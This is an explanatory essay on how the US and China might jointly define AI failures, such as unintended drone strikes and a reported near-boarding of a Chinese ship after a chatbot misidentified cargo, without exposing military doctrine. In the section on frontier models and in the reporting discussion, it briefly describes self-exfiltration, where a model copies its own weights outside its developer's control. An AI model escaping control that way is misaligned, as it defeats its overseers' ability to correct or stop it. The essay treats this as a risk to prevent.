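# How Rival States Can Agree on AI Failures to Avoid Without Revealing Military Doctrine

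## What rivals would agree on and what they would keep secret

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both are building it into their armed forces to sort intelligence, recommend targets and steer drones. Some failures of these systems would endanger both countries. A drone might fire on a foreign ship that nobody had decided to attack, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's computers and run where no one can switch it off. Both governments therefore have a reason to agree on which failures neither will tolerate, but they also have a reason to keep their systems secret, because a rival that understands them is better placed to defeat them. They would need a way to define these failures together without describing the systems.

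A recently reported case shows how ordinary such a failure can look. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a Straits Times article about a CNN report, says that US forces prepared earlier in 2026 to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because US intelligence had reported that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Officials found the error and called the operation off. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the intelligence report had "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately comment, so the story rests on those four people. If they are right, a mistake on one side nearly harmed both, and a reader can understand what went wrong without learning which chatbot the analyst used, what data it had, or how American commanders decide to stop a ship.

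### Four terms and a patrol drone

A *failure mode* is a way an AI system can go wrong, described by what the system does, regardless of how it is built. A *capability* is something a state's systems can do. *Doctrine* is a state's settled view of when and how it will use force, including which decisions it leaves to junior commanders or machines. A *red line* is a behaviour that the parties declare unacceptable in any system, including their own.

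For an armed drone that patrols a strait by itself, range is a capability, and so is the size of the smallest boat its sensors can pick out. The conditions under which it may open fire, and whether a person must approve the shot, are doctrine. Firing on a vessel that nobody chose to attack is a failure. If two governments declare that no drone may ever do this, they have drawn a red line without mentioning range, sensors or orders to fire.

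Much of the military effort is also going into drones. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new command to bring American military drone operations together. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that since 2012 the Pentagon has defined an autonomous weapon system in more or less the same way, as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

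The Pentagon also has a public name for the failure in the example, an "unintended engagement." Its 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, defines this as a use of force that causes "damage to persons or objects that human operators did not intend" to target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a reissue of that directive, has guidelines for making the failures that lead to such engagements rarer and less harmful. The part of the definition about unintended targets could apply to any navy's drone, but the definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Rules of engagement are doctrine, because they are the orders that tell troops when they may fire, and a Chinese officer would have to read the American ones to apply this part of the definition.

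Whether an armed drone has failed can depend on the doctrine of the state that operates it. One state might require a person to approve every shot, while its rival authorizes its drones in advance to fire on any boat that comes within a set distance, which strategists call pre-delegation. If a drone fired on such a boat without a person's approval, it would be malfunctioning under the first state's rules but working correctly under the second's.

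Another complication is that an enemy can cause a failure. The Pentagon's list of what can make a weapon fail includes jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as human error. A drone that hits the wrong ship because the other side fed it a false position has still failed. Describing the failure by its outcome means the owner does not have to list what its drone cannot withstand, but it also means a government might complain of a failure that its own forces provoked.

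### The systems at issue

Much of the worry about AI escaping human control concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. They belong to a wider class that *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) calls foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Training produces *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them, including a thief, can run it. A model could also escape its developer's control by copying its own weights to an outside machine without permission, which is called *self-exfiltration*. An *AI agent* is a model with access to tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account, so it can carry out long tasks in many steps instead of only answering questions.

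*Military decision support* is software that advises commanders by fusing sensor data, drafting plans or ranking targets. It does not fire weapons itself. Its failures are hard to define. If the boarding of the Chinese ship had gone ahead, for example, an officer with full authority would have ordered it. Shoker and colleagues, in their report on a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and a Berkeley security laboratory, use three terms that help. An accident is a malfunction of the system. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators make a situation worse by using AI inappropriately. Unintentional conflict can arise when uncertainty about how algorithms will behave makes signals between states unclear. The near-boarding was partly an accident, because the chatbot was wrong, and partly inadvertent escalation, because people nearly acted on its error. A rule that covered only weapons firing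 by themselves would not have applied to this case.

*Nuclear command and control* consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a leader would order a nuclear strike or withhold one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable with more than 60 participants. Experts there identified eight points where AI can enter the system, including weapons research, maintenance, early warning, planning and advice to the president. They said that AI is already in some components. They thought using it in research was less risky, but using it to advise leaders could be an extreme risk. They worried particularly about speed, because slow diplomatic exchanges through human channels give both sides time to back down.

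The agreements now in prospect are mostly *confidence-building measures*, which are steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lower the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. During the Cold War, rivals set up direct telephone lines, invited observers to each other's exercises and agreed on rules for how their warships should behave at close quarters. An arms limit, by contrast, caps what a party may own, so somebody has to count it. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the planned US–China talks on AI as confidence-building measures. They are voluntary, have no enforcement or verification, and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. The lack of verification suits governments that want to keep their systems secret, because they can promise to call a rival about a drone without letting the rival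 inspect it.

### The case for agreement

The argument that rivals can agree on failures and still keep their secrets has four premises, and it needs all of them.

(1) *Some failures hurt the side whose system fails as well as its rival.* Governments have acted on this belief before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case of a technology's leader sharing it out of self-interest, since both sides stood to gain from preventing accidental escalation. In a 2021 position paper, China's government listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI. Lonergan, who quotes that paper, also describes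 how hard the United States and China are competing, and quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". A government may choose to accept the danger rather than agree to a rule if it believes its own systems fail less often than its rival's, or if it values their speed more than it fears their mistakes.

(2) *Negotiators can describe these failures by outcome, without reference to design.* "Fired on a vessel" and "ran on a computer outside its developer's control" describe outcomes, whether the system is a neural network or something else. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks to rivals of cooperating in four areas of technical AI safety. They judged shared protocols, meaning written statements of good practice, to be among the easier areas for cooperation, especially if governments phrase them as outcomes to reach rather than actions to take. But the words that make an event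 a failure, such as "unintended" or "without permission", refer to what somebody wanted or allowed, which an outsider cannot see.

(3) *Agreeing on the description reveals little.* A protocol records what all the parties already know, so nobody necessarily has to share anything private, as Bucknall and colleagues argue. Likewise, early permissive action links were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons. The Pentagon's definition of unintended engagement has been public since 2012, and the Pentagon states openly that its autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A foreign reader can't tell from that phrase which level the Pentagon considers appropriate for which weapon.

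These are encouraging examples, though the Pentagon wrote its definition alone. Two governments that draft a text together may reveal secrets as they bargain, since each learns something from the phrases the other resists. The risk grows with detail, and Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for protocols that go deep into national security practice. The American nuclear experts want roughly that level of detail. At the February roundtable, they advised specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging any use of AI. That is sensible advice for a government's internal discussions, but a list of which AI systems are involved in which nuclear functions is among the things each rival would most want to hide.

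(4) *A shared description changes behaviour, or at least how the other side interprets an event.* The claim about interpretation is easier to believe. Shoker and colleagues point to a long record of crises that grew out of misperception, to civilian airliners that militaries shot down by mistake, and to false nuclear alarms. They argue that formal and informal rules make states more predictable to one another. If rivals have agreed on a description of a failure, a captain who comes under fire from a drone can consider malfunction as well as attack, and the drone's owner can explain what happened in terms the other government will understand. Changing behaviour would require ministries to design and test their systems against the listed failures, and a shared description cannot compel them to do that. Even the effect on interpretation is limited, because a state that attacks on purpose can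 always claim a malfunction, so the victim may have no reason to believe an honest explanation.

### A word, a prohibition and a procedure

Two governments can agree on what a term means, on a prohibition, or on a procedure for responding when someone breaks the prohibition. They can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others, and reports of an "agreement on AI" seldom make clear which kind they reached.

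A shared word is a term that both sides apply to the same events, and it forbids nothing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest "AI incident", because a common definition would let countries connect their separate systems for monitoring such incidents. Even agreeing on a definition can be hard. Tan (2026), writing about a single government's policy in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

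Governments can announce a shared prohibition, or red line, while its words still mean different things to different people. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, summarise this as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Bucknall and colleagues describe a broader commitment to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control at all. Software that filters early-warning data for a human officer would breach that broader commitment, but it is compatible with the sentence the presidents agreed on. Specialists writing within months of the event took two different prohibitions from that sentence, and two general staffs could certainly do the same in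 a crisis.

A shared procedure specifies who calls whom, how soon, and what the caller has to disclose. It can exist without a common vocabulary. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, reported that the incident channel Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is for "SI incidents" (SI for "super intelligence") in the White House text and for "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. Bucknall and colleagues separate coordination, in which parties acknowledge common views or pursue common goals in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do something jointly. A shared procedure requires collaboration because the other government has to take part, whereas each government can adopt a term or a prohibition on its own.

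A shared term, a prohibition and a procedure also differ in how much they make a government reveal. Suppose the patrol drone has fired on a fishing boat. If the two governments share only a term, both foreign ministries can call the event an unintended engagement and say nothing more. If they share a prohibition, the drone's owner has broken it and has a motive to deny everything. If they share a procedure, the owner has to telephone, and the call confirms that it owned the drone, that the drone was armed, and that the drone's orders did not cover this boat. The first two facts concern capability and the last concerns doctrine. A government unwilling to reveal that much could instead offer to report every shot its drones fire at a foreign vessel, intended or not. The other side would then hear about the event quickly, and the caller would not have to say whether anything had gone wrong.

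## How agreeing on a definition can reveal a secret

The assumption that agreeing on a description reveals little is weakest during negotiations, when each delegation spends months watching what the other proposes, resists and asks to exempt.

The talks that produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, held in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, show how agreeing on a definition can reveal a secret. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all said they wanted a ban, but they also had weapons programmes to protect. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records what each of them asked for. The AI parallels in this section are invented.

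### Five leaks

A state that proposes a clause shows what it fears, or what has already happened to it. China wanted to prohibit any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", a stricter formula than the other four powers wanted. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, explains that China feared it lacked the technology for hydronuclear tests, the very small explosions that the Americans and British favoured. China may also have believed in the principle, but its proposal suggested a technical weakness. Similarly, if a government proposed a ban on feeding false positions to another state's unmanned boats, its rival would wonder how heavily that government's own boats depend on satellite navigation, and whether somebody had already misdirected one.

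A state's objections show what it wants to keep. When Iran proposed closing the nuclear test sites, the United States refused, saying the sites were also research laboratories, which confirmed that it meant to keep using them. In AI talks, a clause might require a person to approve every shot a patrol drone fires. A state that resists the clause probably has drones that can fire without approval, or wants them.

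Diplomats have ways to hide who is objecting. UNIDIR describes "slipstreaming", in which a delegation hides its preference behind another's position, and "fronting", in which a delegation takes a stronger line than its own interests require so that others can keep their objections private. The Americans were fronting for all five nuclear powers when they rejected Iran's proposal. Both tactics need a third party, so neither would work in bilateral talks between the United States and China.

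The numerical limit a state asks for can reveal what its weapons can do. The five powers discussed in private how large an explosion the treaty should still permit, but reports of their figures got out. The United States wanted a limit equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of high explosive, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China refused to name a figure, though others thought it would want around 500 tonnes if there had to be one. The American figure came from a safety standard under which a warhead was considered safe if a sharp knock had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a yield above 1.8 kilograms. Other delegations disliked that limit because, as the Acronym Institute reports, they believed American technology was good enough to gain considerable design information from explosions that small. In the same way, if a draft required drones to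 break off an attack within two seconds of a recall order and one delegation asked for ten, its rival would learn something about how quickly that delegation's drones respond.

The exceptions a state requests from a ban can reveal its plans. When states were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, Britain asked for permission to test the safety of its weapons in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested allowing one such test every five or ten years. France also insisted on keeping the right to acquire simulation technology, which it had not yet perfected. UNIDIR treats this as an early indication that France would probably test again before a ban took effect, and France did so in 1995. A government that wanted to exempt drones that have lost contact with their operators would likewise be giving away a plan, since it evidently expects an enemy to jam its communications and wants the drones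 to keep firing.

Reporting an event shows what a state can detect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to improve detection of a kind of nuclear test that China allegedly conducts in secret. If the United States later announced the date and size of such a test, China would learn how well American detection works. A state's reports about its own accidents can also reveal its capabilities. A government that told its rival about a model's self-exfiltration forty minutes after the event would reveal how closely it monitors its developers' computers. If the government failed to report a self-exfiltration that the rival already knew about, the rival might conclude that the government's monitoring had a gap.

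### How much an objection gives away

An objection to a definition is revealing only if states without the secret would rarely make it. We can calculate how revealing it is with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The following example uses made-up figures.

In a hypothetical negotiation, a state and its rival are discussing a clause that bans weapons that pick their own targets. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the state has such a system. Of the states that have one, 80% object to the clause. Of those that don't, 20% object, perhaps because they hope to build one or because their lawyers dislike the wording. Out of 100 states like this one, 30 have the system and 24 of those object, while 70 lack it and 14 of those object. An objection therefore raises the rival's estimate to 24 out of 38, or about 63%. Of the 62 states that accept, only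 6 have the system, so acceptance lowers the estimate to about 10%.

Accepting the clause therefore also reveals information. A state with no such system may not want its rival to know that, especially if the rival's uncertainty was helping to deter an attack.

A rival can also combine small leaks. In this example, each objection multiplies the odds by four. If the state also objects to a second clause with the same percentages, and its reasons for the two objections are independent, the rival's estimate rises to about 87%. A long, detailed agreement gives the rival many chances to learn from objections.

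A state without the system could bluff by objecting anyway, to hide that it doesn't have it. If such states objected 60% of the time, an objection would raise the estimated probability that a state has the system only to about 36%. But the bluffing states would be opposing a clause they could happily have accepted, and the clause might be dropped as a result.

The better remedy is to reword the clause so that having the system gives a state no extra reason to object. The clause could describe an outcome, such as "No weapon may fire on a vessel that nobody has decided to attack." If states with and without the system object to this wording equally often, the estimate stays at 30% whether or not the delegation objects.

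| Clause and behaviour | Objections from states with the system | Objections from states without it | Estimate after an objection | Estimate after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans a type of weapon | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Same clause, with bluffing | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Bans an outcome | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

A good clause is one that a state would sign whether or not it has the drones, so signing doesn't reveal whether it has them. A clause that both kinds of state always rejected would also reveal nothing, but it would be useless. A clause that both would sign can still bind them unequally, since a state with the drones must keep them from misfiring and a state without them has nothing to do.

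The rival may also be wrong about why a state objects. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq kept obstructing weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. It obstructed them at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and could have used what the inspectors saw. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, in effect assuming that a state without weapons would rarely object. Coe and Vaynman argue that this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. A delegation that resists an AI clause for some unrelated reason could create a similar false belief, and might be unable to correct it without revealing the real reason.

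### Definitions that nobody inspects

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection, which could ease suspicions like these, is usually the obstacle to an agreement. Arms control is rare even though it would save rivals a great deal of money. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. But the inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage worth exploiting. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. No agreement is possible when detecting cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow.

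They distinguish "open" deals, in which a state cooperates with monitoring, from "closed" deals, in which its rival relies on its own spies and satellites. An AI definition that nobody inspects would be a closed deal. In their model, a closed deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Secretly arming costs a state *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth *G* more than getting caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the state risks by cheating. *S* is the benefit the deal creates, which the rival can use to reward compliance and can withdraw if the state cheats. In the model, a successful attempt always comes to light, while the rival detects an unsuccessful one with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future. A closed deal can survive if τ is high or the temptation is low.

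Arms control between the world wars fits this pattern. The naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and everyone would hear about it. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, which a state could expand quickly from its civilian population and factories. Inspectors could have checked these forces, but Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

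By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races they studied made up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a different role. She argues that uncertainty about a rival's internal changes can lead states that had relied on informal understandings to make lightly monitored agreements.

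One way to apply the model to AI failures is to ask what an outsider could see. A drone that shoots at a foreign ship is as hard to miss as a battleship under construction. An AI system that copies itself between computers inside its own country may leave no trace that a foreign government can find, so τ could be close to zero.

The temptation to cheat also differs from that in an ordinary arms race, because nobody gains from a drone that attacks the wrong ship. If *G* is small enough to make the right-hand side negative, the condition holds even when τ is zero. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which arming isn't worth its cost, because rivals would then need no deal. But a state can gain from practices that make accidents more likely, such as letting drones fire without waiting for a person. The temptation to cheat returns with such practices, and the rival may notice only after something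 has gone wrong.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call for precise definitions of capabilities and verification by several parties, with agreements about which weights, code, training data and logs states would share for inspection. They acknowledge the trade-off between verification and secrecy as an objection, and they describe getting the leading military powers to open their AI systems willingly as a hurdle that seems insurmountable at present. They also note that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make a catastrophic decision. Unless cryptographic methods can one day prove compliance without exposing the system, defining failures by outcome is more practical, even if it leaves out much of what Fujimoto and Benz want to control.

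A government usually can't reassure its rival just by describing its safeguards. Fearon (1995) explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War harms both sides, so rivals would do better to share what they know about their relative strength and settle the dispute accordingly. But each side also wants a good bargain, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. In Fearon's model, if a state can announce anything without penalty, its rival makes the same demand whatever the state announces.

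Revealing a military advantage can also destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russians, but they had no reason to believe a mere statement, and explaining convincingly how it planned to win would have made Japan's plan less likely to work.

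The good clause protects the secret because states with safe drones and states with dangerous ones would both sign it. For the same reason, a signature is no evidence that a state's drones are safe, so it cannot reassure rivals. According to Fearon, a signal is informative only if it carries a burden that a less capable or less determined state would be unwilling to accept. He allows an exception for rivals who meet often enough in similar situations to build reputations. This might apply to two navies that operate in the same waters every week, but probably not to two laboratories that each expect one serious escape in a decade.

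If signing proves nothing, a definition can still help rivals coordinate. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) argues that rivals who want to limit a conflict have to find the same limit, often without being able to discuss it, and that they tend to settle on an option that stands out to both, now known as a focal point. Schelling's example is poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" needs no explanation, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. A limit based on a difference in kind is easier to recognise than one based on quantity, which is another reason to avoid numerical thresholds.

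Schelling also shows that one side can set a meeting point without the other's agreement. If one of two parachutists remarks before an accident that he would always head for the highest hill, the other will probably go there too, even if he thought the idea stupid, because it is the only suggestion both have heard. A government could likewise publish a definition of an AI failure without asking its rival to accept or reject it. There would then be no objection to interpret, though the government would still reveal something by proposing the definition.

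Rivals can keep to a limit even when one of them denies it. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling recalls that Soviet officials in the 1960s rejected the idea that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless if every war had to go nuclear. He says this was arms control as real as a signed treaty. The spending was also the sort of costly signal that Fearon describes.

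Schelling's best examples are things that both sides can see, such as gas, a nuclear explosion or an army crossing a river. Human approval of a shot is harder to see, because the captain of the ship under fire cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. "No shot without human approval" is as simple as "no gas", but it would be much harder to use as a shared limit in a crisis.

### When vague wording helps

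Negotiators worried about leaks may choose wording so vague that it hides disagreement as well as secrets. If two navies banned "unauthorised" drone fire without agreeing whether standing orders count as authorisation, one government would complain of a breach after the first incident and the other would sincerely deny it. They might be worse off than with no rule, because each would think the other was lying.

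China made a version of this argument in the test-ban talks, asking for "strict, precise and clear-cut texts" with no loopholes that could lead to disputes. It had a stake in this because it suspected that the more advanced nuclear powers would make better use of any loophole.

Diplomats defend some vagueness as *constructive ambiguity*, leaving a phrase open on purpose so that parties who disagree can both sign. They can then settle what they agree on without waiting for the rest, and nobody has to explain a secret programme in order to argue about a word. Exact wording can also cause quarrels. Schelling notes in *Arms and Influence* that open negotiation offers "too many ways" for the choice of language to favour one party (passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026).

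The term "nuclear explosion" is a hard test of this defence. Britain, France, Russia and the United States at first tried to keep a definition out of the treaty because they wanted room for very small tests. The final text bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and does not define an explosion. The argument over how many kilograms or tonnes of yield to permit ended separately, after France and the United States backed a zero-yield ban in August 1995. Zero was an obvious focal point and, unlike the earlier figures, was not tied to any particular country's laboratories.

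In some ways the ambiguity worked. The five powers signed the treaty without describing their small experiments to one another in the text, and none has openly conducted a test explosion since. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups, 187 states have signed the treaty, and it has established a global norm against test explosions.

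It has worked much less well for explosions near zero yield. The treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until it enters into force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

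The missing definition caused only part of this, since even a perfect one would not help a seismometer detect a well-muffled test. But the treaty's wording leaves room to argue about whether a tiny release of energy counts as an explosion, and without inspections the accuser and the accused also have no agreed way to establish the facts. Leaving "explosion" undefined did little harm for large explosions, which anyone would recognise, but more for the small ones that the laboratories most wanted to keep.

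For the patrol drone, the two navies could safely leave "drone" undefined, because neither is likely to dispute that a drone fired. They would have to settle whether standing orders count as a decision to attack, because how they judge the first serious incident may depend on it. They could agree that a shot under standing orders is the owner's decision, and that the owner is as responsible for it as for any other attack. Neither navy would have to show its orders to agree to this. But a state that relies heavily on such orders might resist that wording more than one that doesn't, and its rival would notice the resistance.

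## Unsanctioned escalation

*Unsanctioned escalation* is an increase in conflict that an AI system causes without an order from anyone with the authority to give one. Rivals have trouble applying this definition because they seldom know who has that authority. Even if two navies agree that a government is responsible for every shot its drones fire, they may disagree about whether anyone chose to fire a particular shot. This matters in a crisis because a government is more likely to retaliate if it thinks its rival decided to attack than if it thinks a machine malfunctioned.

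The parties also need to agree on what counts as escalation. American forces at war with Iran might regard boarding a suspicious freighter as routine, but China would probably consider it a serious hostile act if the ship were Chinese. The parties could name a few acts that both consider grave, such as firing on, ramming or boarding the other's vessels, without agreeing on a complete scale of escalation.

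### Orders and intentions

The simplest definition of unsanctioned escalation covers any action that nobody ordered. Suppose a patrol drone has orders only to watch, but its software mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat and the drone opens fire. If the owner discloses the drone's orders, both navies can call the shot unsanctioned.

The word "nobody" in the definition needs some limits, though. The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war* discusses an incident involving a craft built by Seasats, a small American defence manufacturer. Seasats has some contracts with the US military, but the incident seems to have happened independently of any military command. Military doctrine has always rested on the assumption that a state's leaders sent any ship or plane that turns up near another state's forces. If a private operator sends a craft somewhere and it goes there, no government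 has ordered the voyage, but no AI system has failed either. The definition would have to either exclude actions that private operators chose or hold governments responsible for what their companies do.

Standing orders make it harder to tell whether a shot was sanctioned. Suppose the drone may fire on any boat that comes within 500 metres and ignores a radio warning. A fishing boat with a dead engine and a broken radio drifts inside that distance, and the drone fires. An admiral approved shots of this kind by signing the order months ago, but nobody ordered this one. The state that owns the drone could call the shot sanctioned or unsanctioned, depending on whether it would rather look ruthless or careless.

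A definition based on the commander's intent fits the case of the drifting boat better, because the admiral wanted to stop attack boats and the drone, though acting within its authority, did something the admiral never wanted. Armed forces already think in these terms. The Pentagon, for example, defines an unintended engagement by reference to what operators intended. But a rival can't check what the owner intended, so after any embarrassing attack the owner can claim that it never meant its orders to apply to such a case. If the owner likes the result, it can instead present the attack as policy.

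Neither definition deals well with cases where a person gives an order because an AI system supplied false information. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship was one such case.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the false intelligence circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. Schuler (2026) summarises how this happened in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the answer as an ordinary-looking intelligence report.

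That second use may have done as much harm as the first. Commanders might have doubted a chatbot's answer on a screen, but this one reached them in the format they were used to. They treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) points out in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's Global Times.

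Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's account of how close the operation came to starting. Two of the four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped to generate it, and found the mistake about the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with the discovery, but CNN credits the officials. If CNN is right, the operation stopped because someone other than the report's writer checked the evidence.

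If unsanctioned escalation means only actions that nobody ordered, the boarding doesn't qualify, because commanders would have ordered it. A definition based on the commander's intent has to be stretched to cover it, because the commanders meant to board that very ship, though they presumably wouldn't have wanted to if they had known the truth. If "outside the commander's intent" includes everything a commander would regret on learning the facts, then every military mistake counts as unsanctioned.

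A definition that covers actions *a person approved on the basis of false AI output* fits the case much better, but it requires someone to show that the AI output made the difference. A commander might have had other reasons to board, and proving that the false report was decisive would mean disclosing what else the commander knew. If the analyst had misread the manifest unaided and used AI only to format the report, the same boarding would probably fall outside the definition, even though the harm to China would have been the same.

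"Unsanctioned" is also an odd word for such a boarding, since the people with authority to approve it would have done so. "Inadvertent escalation", the term from the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, is more accurate. The same list could include both failures under different names, because different precautions prevent them.

### Involvement, judgement and control

Governments often answer worries about military AI by promising that people will remain responsible. In the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the moderator cited Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command. Cooper had confirmed that the command uses AI in various ways and noted that humans make the final "kinetic" decisions, meaning decisions to use force. The boarding of the Chinese ship would have been consistent with that assurance.

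Human *involvement* means only that a person takes part somewhere. Requiring it would still allow an officer to approve a list of targets in a few seconds without seeing the evidence, or a sailor to launch a drone in the morning and learn in the evening what it had shot. People were involved at every stage of the ship episode. An analyst asked the question, commanders accepted the answer, and boarding teams got ready.

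Human judgement means that a person weighs whether to act, but how much the phrase requires depends on what the person must weigh, and when. A strict reading requires someone to consider the particular target, with evidence they can question and enough time to do so. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is looser. A commander can exercise judgement in deciding to send out an autonomous weapon, which then selects its targets without further intervention. That would permit the shot at the drifting fishing boat. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI also make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement, as Schuler notes, so a requirement of this kind already existed when the commanders accepted the false report.

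Human *control* means that people can direct, correct or stop a system. A rule requiring only human control would permit a drone to choose and attack targets by itself, provided someone could call it off in time. The ship operation was under human control throughout, and officials used that control to stop it. But the power to stop an operation helps only if people suspect that something is wrong. Taken alone, the 2024 promise to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons would allow a president to launch them because of a false AI warning.

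An officer who holds a stop button but believes everything on the screen has control without judgement. The reverse happens when an operator sees that a drone has picked the wrong boat but cannot recall it. Control is more urgent for drones, while careful judgement would have prevented the preparations against the Chinese ship. An agreement that uses the two words interchangeably would let each government adopt whichever meaning suits its existing practice.

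### Authority given in advance

One navy might let a lieutenant approve a drone's shot at a foreign patrol boat, while another might reserve that decision for the fleet commander. To call a rival's shot unsanctioned, a government would need to know which of the rival's officers can authorise what, and how their powers change when tension rises. This part of doctrine is particularly sensitive because an enemy could use it to work out which headquarters to cut off and which ships could still fight afterwards.

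Pre-delegation is the hardest case because someone did give an order, but before the facts were known. States also have reason to keep the order's conditions secret. An enemy that learned of the 500-metre rule could keep its attack boats just outside the line, or send a fishing boat across it to provoke an incident. When the authority is delegated to a machine, the conditions depend partly on its sensors and software, so revealing those conditions can expose capability as well as doctrine.

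The parties could agree on a few acts, such as firing on a crewed vessel, that would count as unsanctioned if the only approval was given in advance. A state would remain free to pre-delegate defence against missiles and drones, and would not have to say whether it had. Accepting all advance approval would let a state excuse almost anything its machines did, while rejecting all of it would make it a breach for a ship's automatic defences to shoot down an incoming missile, since nobody has time to approve each shot.

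That compromise leaves out fights between machines. Suppose two rivals each keep a swarm of uncrewed boats in the strait. One side's boats have orders to block any craft that comes within 300 metres and to fire on any source of jamming. The other side's boats have orders to jam the radio of any craft that blocks them. A current carries one boat off course, and half a minute later the swarms are shooting at each other. Every boat has followed its orders. Each government can truthfully deny choosing to start a fight, and each can blame the other, one for the jamming and the other for the first shot.

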